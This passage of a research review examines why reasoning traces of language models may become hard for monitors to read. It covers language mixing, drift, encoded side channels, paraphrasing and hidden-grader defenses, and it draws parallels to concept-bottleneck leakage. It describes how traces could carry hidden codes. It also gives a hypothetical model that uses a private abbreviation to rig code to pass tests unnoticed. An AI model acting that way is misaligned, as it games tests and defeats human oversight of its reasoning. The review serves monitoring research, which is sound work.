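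However, the model in that run could no longer solve the equations reliably. Unlike in the other runs, the monitor also had instructions to tolerate missing steps, which made omission less useful. When a 7-billion-parameter model faced a monitor with the same instructions, the reward for shared information almost fully restored monitor accuracy. That reward discourages omission but not encoding. A working code would have earned the highest total reward in this task, as in the worked example of a reward that favours encoding, but no run produced one while also solving the equations well.

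In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) first trained three models in ways that made their traces less useful to monitors, such as compressing the traces or training against a monitor. They then applied the same objective, training for shared information, which restored most or all of the lost usefulness. The same training also made models with undamaged traces easier to monitor. These results suggest that a bypass learned in training can be reversed, at least in models that researchers degraded on purpose.

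### Mixed languages

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training on a much larger scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning alone to teach a model, *DeepSeek-R1-Zero*, to reason. The reward depended on correct answers and a required format, with no constraint on how the model reasoned. Its score on AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

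For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first collected thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning and then added a language consistency reward:

consistency = number of words in the target language / total number of words

A trace with 180 English words out of 200 would earn a language reward of 0.9 if the target language were English. DeepSeek reports that this reward made traces more readable but slightly reduced performance. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 still mixed languages despite the reward. The reward measures only which language the words belong to, so even a perfect score would not show that the words keep their usual meanings or that the answer depends on them.

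Other results suggest that mixing languages can help a model. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) identifies reinforcement learning as the main trigger and reports that models mix languages more on harder questions. On a set of math problems, models scored higher when they could mix English and Chinese than when the software forced them to use one language. That comparison could exaggerate the benefit, because forcing a model out of a habit may hurt it even if the habit is useless. Better evidence comes from a small classifier that predicted whether each possible switch would help. Guiding the text with its predictions produced better results than using a single language. The paper calls mixing "a deliberate strategy", but these experiments only measure whether mixing is useful, so they can't establish intent.

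*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* found that models did better on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese when they had to reason in Latin or Chinese script. A likely explanation is that models reason better in languages that were common in their training data. If so, mixing languages would help through the ordinary meanings of the words, which a bilingual reader can follow. It would be neither a bypass nor an encoded side channel, though a monitor that knows only one of the languages could still fail to follow the reasoning.

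### Strange and illegible text

Some traces are hard to read in any language. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, reproduce a nearly unintelligible fragment of reasoning from an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. They call the movement away from normal human writing "language drift" and define it as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from human text to the model's text, including both the trace and the answer.

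Rewarding only the answer provably permits unlimited drift, because the reward stays the same if the model changes the trace without affecting the answer. Supervised training, in which a model imitates written examples, puts a finite limit on drift because the model has to stay close to those examples. The proof establishes how much drift each kind of training allows, but doesn't predict how much will occur.

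Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift always limits the highest reward a model can earn, and conclude that monitoring may become impossible to improve without harming performance. The theorem doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Suppose human text gives the right answer 90% of the time and one wrong answer 10% of the time, while a model writes the same traces as people but gives the right answer with probability r. The drift is then

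0.9 ln(0.9/r) + 0.1 ln(0.1/(1 − r))

This is about 0.37 nats when r is 0.999 and about 1.06 nats when r is 0.999999, and it grows without limit as r approaches 1. The model earns more reward and drifts further from human text only because it makes fewer mistakes, while its traces stay the same. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that it still counts because the trace is then followed by a different answer than before. Even so, the theorem doesn't show that readable traces must reduce performance.

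Their experiments give more direct evidence about traces. They trained three small models on school mathematics, either by having them imitate worked solutions or by rewarding correct answers. Three other models then read increasing portions of each trace, without the question, and guessed the trained model's answer. The table gives the area between the legibility curves for the two training methods, which is negative if the reward-trained model's traces were harder to read. The second column compares versions with similar accuracy.

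| Model | Best versions | Similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference to how much each model had to learn. The untrained Qwen model could already solve many of the problems, but it often kept writing after its answer and made up new questions. Much of its improvement came from learning to stop. The other two models had to learn to solve problems they had mostly failed. Sullivan and Koller think the search for new ways to solve problems also produces new ways of writing. This explanation is plausible, but with only three models and one set of problems, they can't rule out that other differences between the models explain the result.

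They also found that Llama and Gemma models trained with rewards had more trouble reading traces from other reward-trained runs than models trained on worked solutions had reading each other's. They take this as a sign that each reward-trained run drifted in its own direction. Part of the difference may be because the supervised models all imitated the same worked solutions, which would make their traces easier for one another to read.

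Sullivan and Koller checked that the models used their traces to produce answers, which is evidence against a bypass. They didn't measure the steganographic gap, so the results don't establish that there was an encoded side channel either.

According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose found in 2025 that leading reasoning models sometimes write nonsensical passages within otherwise valid traces. Removing them considerably reduced performance. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that Jose identified the passages with an AI judge that looked for meaningless text, while other researchers define legibility by whether a person can follow the reasoning.

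The drop in performance is the strongest evidence that strange text can be useful to a model. But the passages could be useful without being a hidden code. The extra tokens alone may have helped, as filler dots can, or the passages may be compressed notes that a judge mistook for nonsense. Replacing each passage with one dot per token would test the first explanation. If performance still fell, the content of the passage probably mattered, and researchers could then test whether another capable model can use it.

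## Which remedies for leakage carry over to text, and should all leakage be removed?

Most of the remedies researchers have tried for leakage in concept bottleneck models use the true value of each concept, either to train the reader or to judge how much a score contains beyond the concept it is named after. A reasoning trace has no true values, so these remedies carry over to text only if something else can replace those values. Leakage also makes some models more accurate, which raises the question of whether developers should remove all of it.

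### Hard concepts and a reader trained on true values

The most direct remedy combines hard concepts with independent training. Havasi and colleagues train the writer to predict the concepts and train the reader on their true values. When the model is in use, the software makes 200 random yes-or-no draws from the writer's concept probabilities. If the writer gives webbed feet a probability of 0.7, the reader receives "yes" in about 70% of the draws and "no" in the rest. The prediction is the average of the reader's answers. A change in the probability still shifts this average, but only in proportion to the change. The reader can't use 0.96 as a code for a mallard and 0.91 as a code for a goose, because it receives only "yes" or "no" in each draw.

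When an animal must have either fur or scales, drawing the two concepts separately will sometimes produce an animal with both or neither. Havasi and colleagues solve this by predicting the concepts in sequence, so that each prediction depends on the values already drawn. Once fur is drawn as "yes", the probability of scales falls to zero. Corrections also affect earlier concepts. If a person sets scales to "yes", the software gives no weight to draws with fur.

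They tested these models on the bird photographs and on hospital records. The hospital task is to predict a warning score from 0 to 15 using 22 concepts, such as severe fever. The concept columns show how often a model got every concept right at once.

| Model | Birds: concepts | Birds: species | Hospital: concepts | Hospital: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | 38.7% | 45.9% |
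| Soft, joint (λ = 0.1) | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Hard, concepts in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

Hard concepts predicted in sequence nearly matched the joint model on birds and slightly beat it on the hospital task. Havasi and colleagues credit their design with the large gain in concept accuracy on birds, but something else probably caused some of that gain. The soft independent model and the plain hard model train their concept predictors on the same objective, so preventing leakage can't explain the 20-point difference between them. The hard model trained for 150 passes through the bird data and the soft one for 60. On the hospital data, where both trained for 20 passes, their concept accuracy was identical.

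The sequence also takes longer to train. Havasi and colleagues report that training on the bird data takes about 4.6 hours, compared with about 53 minutes for a soft model.

### A separate reader and a reworded trace

Predicting concepts in sequence adds nothing for text, because a language model already chooses each token based on the ones before it. But a reasoning model lacks a separate reader that learned from something other than the writer's output. Developers could supply one by having one model write the trace and another produce the answer. The second model would learn to use written reasoning from text with a known meaning, such as human-written worked solutions, and never from the first model's traces. A code that only the first model could decode would then have no effect on the answer. Choosing a second model with different starting weights should also help, since subliminal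 learning was much weaker between models that didn't share them.

This protection weakens if the writer's reward depends on the reader's success, because the writer can then learn whatever wording works on that reader, including wording that exploits odd associations from the reader's pretraining. If the reader also keeps learning, the two are again trained jointly, as in Markovian training, where one network both writes and reads. Using a separate reader may reduce accuracy only slightly for ordinary traces. Cheng and colleagues found that other models given a complete trace nearly matched its writer, although many of those traces stated the answer.

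The closest equivalent to rounding a score is to paraphrase the trace before anything reads it, so the original choice between equivalent wordings no longer reaches the reader. In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt found that, under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited even the best encoding schemes they had built to an average of 3 bits per kilobyte of text. That result is less reassuring for today's long traces, because at that rate a 1,000-token trace of roughly 4 kilobytes could still carry about 12 bits, more than enough for a multiple-choice answer. The result also assumes a paraphraser too weak to understand the code.

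Rewriting also can't restore what a trace leaves out. It acts on an encoded side channel but has no effect on a bypass.

### An extra channel that people can switch off

Hard concepts can't make up for concepts missing from the list, so Havasi and colleagues give the model a second set of yes-or-no concepts without labels (100 for the bird data), which they call a side channel. This channel is declared, unlike an encoded side channel, so people know where the unexplained information is and can measure how much the prediction depends on it.

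They can also switch the channel off. A small additional network learns to predict the unlabelled values from the named concepts alone, and the software can draw from these predictions instead of from the writer's estimates. Suppose that mallards and geese are equally common and fit the same named concepts, and that one unlabelled concept separates them. The model identifies the right bird when the channel is on, but gives the two birds even odds when it is off.

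Havasi and colleagues trained models on only part of each concept list. These models were as accurate as soft joint models when the channel was on, and as accurate as hard models without a channel when it was off. The researchers conclude that the channel holds exactly the information that a joint model leaks. Equal accuracy doesn't establish this, because two models can be equally accurate while using different information. The results on corrections are more informative. Koh and colleagues had worried that a model with such a channel would pass the answer through it and ignore the concepts. On the hospital data, corrections worked as well as in a model trained on every concept. On the bird data, they were less effective only when the model had learned one or two groups of concepts.

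Mahinpei and colleagues had less success when they added an unlabelled score to a joint model, as it did not reliably collect the missing information. This is probably because their named scores were soft, so the missing information could go into them as easily as into the new score, whereas Havasi and colleagues' named concepts could not hold it.

A reasoning model's access to the prompt is already a large extra channel. Removing the prompt before the model answers closes this channel, and the resulting loss of accuracy roughly indicates how much the trace leaves out. Developers could also let a model write some notes in a marked section that it need not explain. A monitor could then locate the unexplained text, and deleting it would show how much the answer depended on it. The marked section would remove one reason to hide information elsewhere, but the model could still do so by varying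 the wording of the rest of its trace, as Mahinpei and colleagues' model could vary its named scores.

### A penalty on extra information

Almudévar and colleagues keep soft scores but make extra information costly. Their training gives each yes-or-no concept a target, 3 if it is true and −3 if it is false, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the writer's score. With s for the score before noise and t for the target, the penalty is

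γ · (s − t)² / 2

where the weight γ sets how strict the penalty is. Suppose γ is 1 and the score for webbed feet is 3.4 for mallards and 2.6 for geese. The penalty is only 0.08 for each bird, but because of the noise, the best possible reader could tell them apart from this score only 66% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, it would need scores of about 4.6 and 1.4, and the penalty would rise to 1.35. Without noise, a reader can use even a tiny difference between scores.

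A strong penalty removed all measurable leakage from the rendered images described earlier, but leakage was harder to remove from photographs. The table uses the same leakage measure as the earlier MPI3D and Shapes3D results.

| Collection | Leakage, no penalty | Leakage, strong penalty | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (rendered shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
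| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy is no cause for concern, because it shows that predictions rely less on information outside the named concepts. That is plausible for the rendered shapes, but on CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by more than three points while leakage barely changed, so lower accuracy is not a reliable sign of less leakage. They suggest that complete removal depends on how capable the image network is. The model's mistakes may also contribute to the remaining leakage. It got only about 85% of the CIFAR-10 concepts right, and a wrong score can reveal something about an image even if it lies exactly on one of the two targets.

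They also report that models which pass on hard concepts in sequence hold about as much extra information as ordinary ones (28.2% and 28.1% on MPI3D). The measurement covers the layer before rounding, so it doesn't show that the hard models leak. The hard model's accuracy on MPI3D was 24.2%, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary model, so the extra information evidently didn't reach the part of the model that reads the concepts.

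A weak or medium penalty gave the best results when people corrected some of the concepts. The penalty's strength is hard to choose in practice because nobody has labels for the attributes that a concept list leaves out. Almudévar and colleagues propose choosing it with measures that need only the scores and the named concepts. One such measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, ranked models much as the leakage estimates did, but Parisini and colleagues found it unreliable in their tests.

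The penalty applies to the difference between each score and the score predicted from the concept's true value. A version for text would penalize any wording that the surface meaning doesn't explain. But a trace comes with no separate statement of its surface meaning, and another model's summary is an unreliable substitute.

Penalties that keep a trained model close to the original take less computation. They compare the trace with what the original model would have written for the same prompt, so they penalize new, readable steps as well as private codes. The reward for information shared between trace and output has the opposite weakness, because a private code can raise it as easily as plain words can.

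### Confining the leak and completing the list

The decision tree in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* can both measure and confine leakage. When the tree is used as a model's reader, soft scores affect only the groups of examples that hard concepts can't separate further.

In one case, the hard concepts could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The tree separated them using the writer's probability that the bird had a solid breast pattern, which was below 70% for the red-bellied species. A person can read this rule, decide whether it makes sense, and return to the hard concepts if it doesn't.

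The table compares the accuracy of three ways of using concepts, all with a decision tree as the reader. The digit concepts describe shape, such as thickness and length. The bird models used 45 of the usual 112 concepts, and the patient models predicted survival after intensive care.

| Concepts that the reader receives | Digits | Birds | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 47.20% | 46.51% | 81.65% |
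| Hard, with soft scores in some groups | 49.62% | 47.39% | 82.05% |
| Soft throughout | 48.42% | 55.59% | 83.05% |

On the bird data, confining the leak lost most of its benefit. The method also measures how much each group gains. In a smaller test with three digits, soft scores from a sequentially trained writer helped in only 3 of 15 groups. In one of these, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 57.7% with an estimated leak of 0.23 bits. With a jointly trained writer, six groups leaked, and the same group reached 80.7% accuracy with a leak of 0.97 bits.

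A similar comparison could help researchers find suspicious traces. They could give a model reworded traces and look for problems that it solves only with the original wording. They would still have to check that the rewording had preserved the meaning, but in far fewer traces.

Adding the missing concepts removes the need for leakage. On the birds, the tree method's estimate of total leakage fell as the researchers supplied more groups of concepts. Part of that fall may come from the method itself, because more hard concepts let the first stage divide the birds into smaller groups, and the second stage can't split a group that is near the minimum size. Havasi and colleagues' completeness score also rose towards 1 as they added concepts, but it reached 1 on the birds before accuracy on the true concepts had peaked. They explain that some attributes help identify a species but may be hidden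 in a photograph, such as the colour of a belly facing away from the camera.

The main drawback of a longer concept list is that it needs more labels. A reasoning model can name something new without labels, so the equivalent remedy for text is to let the model write down what it uses. This means not penalizing content that the task requires, even when that content is unwelcome.

### Keeping graders from seeing the trace

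Developers can avoid such penalties by hiding the trace from whatever assigns the reward. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI's guidelines include a rule that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning.

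The rule removes direct pressure on the trace. In the earlier example, a model could state a fact, omit it or encode it. Removing the penalty removed the model's reason to prefer the code, but the reward doesn't favour plain words either.

Pressure through the answer remains. With x for the prompt, z for the trace, o for the output and R(o) for a reward that depends only on the output, training changes the model's weights in the direction

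∇E[R(o)] = E[R(o) · (∇ log p(z | x) + ∇ log p(o | x, z))]

The grader supplies only R(o), but R(o) also multiplies the first term in the brackets, which concerns the probability of the trace. When an output scores well, training therefore makes the trace that preceded it more likely, whether or not that trace is honest or readable. This happened in Anwar and colleagues' experiments, where a monitor failed on two of three tasks even though the reward never depended on the trace.

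Graders can also affect the trace by judging the answer. If they mark down answers that admit to a shortcut, the model learns to leave out such admissions. It could then start leaving them out of the trace too, because the same weights write both. A length penalty on the trace would also put direct pressure on it, even though a program can count tokens without reading them.

Developers can grade reasoning traces by accident, so keeping the rule against it takes care. OpenAI disclosed that graders had access to the traces in some of the training of its recent models, and presented evidence that this had not made the traces less useful to monitors. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, a reviewer from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

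Hiding the trace leaves other causes of damage in place, so developers also need to measure the result. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company tests how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour both during training and before release.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake when the concept list is incomplete. He thinks few people would accept the resulting loss of accuracy, and that the aim should be to control where the extra information goes. Researchers who study the internal features of language models already work this way, trying to locate the information about a concept without removing everything else.

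He calls leakage benign if each concept's representation can be split into a part that a correction overwrites and a leftover part, and if two conditions hold. R is all the leftover parts together.

- Sufficiency: R contains everything about the answer that the concepts miss, so I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).
- Localisation: what a concept says about the answer is in the part that a correction overwrites, so a correction changes the concept and leaves R intact.

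To encourage this, he adds a term to the training objective. It measures the error on the answer after every concept has been set to its true value. The reader then has C and R, and the lowest error it can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training can't change H(Y | C), so the only way to reduce this error further is to put more of the missing information into R. In the mallard and goose example, H(Y | C) is 1 bit if they're equally common, and an R that distinguishes them reduces the error to zero. The term therefore rewards leakage that corrections don't erase. Independent training is the limiting case in which this term outweighs all the others.

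The derivation assumes localisation without establishing it. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localisation to arise because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a concept's value where a correction has placed it is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere.

He tested the idea on the bird photographs using 7 of the 28 groups of concepts (22 concepts). His main example is a hybrid model with 500 unlabelled units alongside the named concepts. Trained with the extra term, it identified 73.31% of the birds, compared with 47.61% for an independent model. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, with average AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939. The hybrid also responded well to corrections, and after several of them it was more accurate than the independent model was with every concept corrected.

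Without the extra term, the same hybrid design and several other leaky models barely improved when he corrected their concepts, and some got worse. With the complete list of 112 concepts, they all improved, though less than the independent model. Leakage was therefore most likely to interfere with corrections when the concept list was incomplete, which is also when the models most needed the leaked information. The extra term largely solved this problem.

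Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with the extra term, treating 22 of its internal units as concepts during corrections but never training it to predict the concepts. More surprisingly, the network still learned to respond to corrections, and the units came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

The results held on four more collections, with some limits. One had 717 classes and only about 20 images of each, so he randomly switched off 75% of the unlabelled units during training to keep the models from memorising images. On a set of animal photographs, using 9 of 85 concepts, joint models with one soft score per concept started out more accurate than independent models but became less accurate as he corrected the scores. Each correction overwrote the leaked information that the score carried. Leakage and reliable correction can therefore coexist, but only in a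 model that keeps the extra information where corrections don't overwrite it.

The hybrid model puts the missing information in a declared extra channel, much like the one Havasi and colleagues use. The two papers disagree more about the word "leakage" than about what to build. The strongest results in the defence of leakage therefore support a separate channel for missing information more than they support named scores that contain more than their names suggest.

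Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that leaky models can be as interpretable as others by the usual measures. For each species, he listed the five units with the largest weights in the hybrid's reader and in the independent model's reader. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same. Two independent models trained from different starting points shared 4.45, but a hybrid trained without the extra term shared only 2.01 with the independent model. This is good evidence that the hybrid uses the named concepts in the normal way, but it doesn't show how much the other 500 units matter, because many small weights can add up. The 26-point gain in accuracy suggests that together they matter a great deal.

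He adds that no model, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing. This seems to confuse the prediction with the true answer. A hard model that can't separate a mallard from a goose gives both even odds, and anyone who knows the concepts and the reader can work out why. The concepts explain the model's output even though they don't explain which bird is in the photograph. In a leaky model, they don't fully explain either the output or the bird's identity.

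### Accurate answers and uninformed monitors

The defence of leakage depends on the concepts being incomplete, but a reasoning model can usually write down whatever it needs. Some gaps may remain, because a model might recognise a pattern it can't describe. It might also develop shorthand because short notes take less computation to write. If it answers correctly and people can still correct the steps they understand, the shorthand would seem as harmless as the unlabelled units in the hybrid model.

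Leakage that meets the sufficiency and localisation conditions may still be a problem for a monitor. Suppose a model that writes programs uses an abbreviation for "return the values that the tests expect". The abbreviation gives the model the information it needs for its output, so it meets the sufficiency condition. Changing a readable step elsewhere in the trace has the expected effect, as localisation requires. Yet a monitor that doesn't know the abbreviation can't tell that the program is rigged.

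Both conditions refer to the answer Y, but the monitor's target is something other than Y. The loan summaries in an earlier experiment had the same problem, since they revealed the decision but not its basis.

A version of the extra training term could still be useful for text. Where developers have verified solutions, they could replace a trace's readable steps with correct ones and train the model to answer from them. This should make the model depend more on the readable steps and less on a bypass. It would not require the model to explain its shorthand, just as the original term does not require names for the 500 unlabelled units.

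The defence also does not answer the concern that matters most to a monitor. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make it easier for a model to learn shortcuts, such as relying on a coincidence in the data, and that such models may generalise badly or treat people unfairly. He sets the issue aside because neural networks in general learn shortcuts. Makonnen and colleagues, by contrast, describe leakage as itself "an instance of shortcut learning".

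Treating the two problems separately is reasonable for a bird classifier, where the aim is to name the species. A monitor, however, reads a trace largely to find shortcuts, such as a program written only to pass its tests. Good accuracy and reliable corrections therefore don't show that shorthand in a trace is benign. Developers would also have to test whether a reader who doesn't know the shorthand can answer the monitor's questions from the trace.
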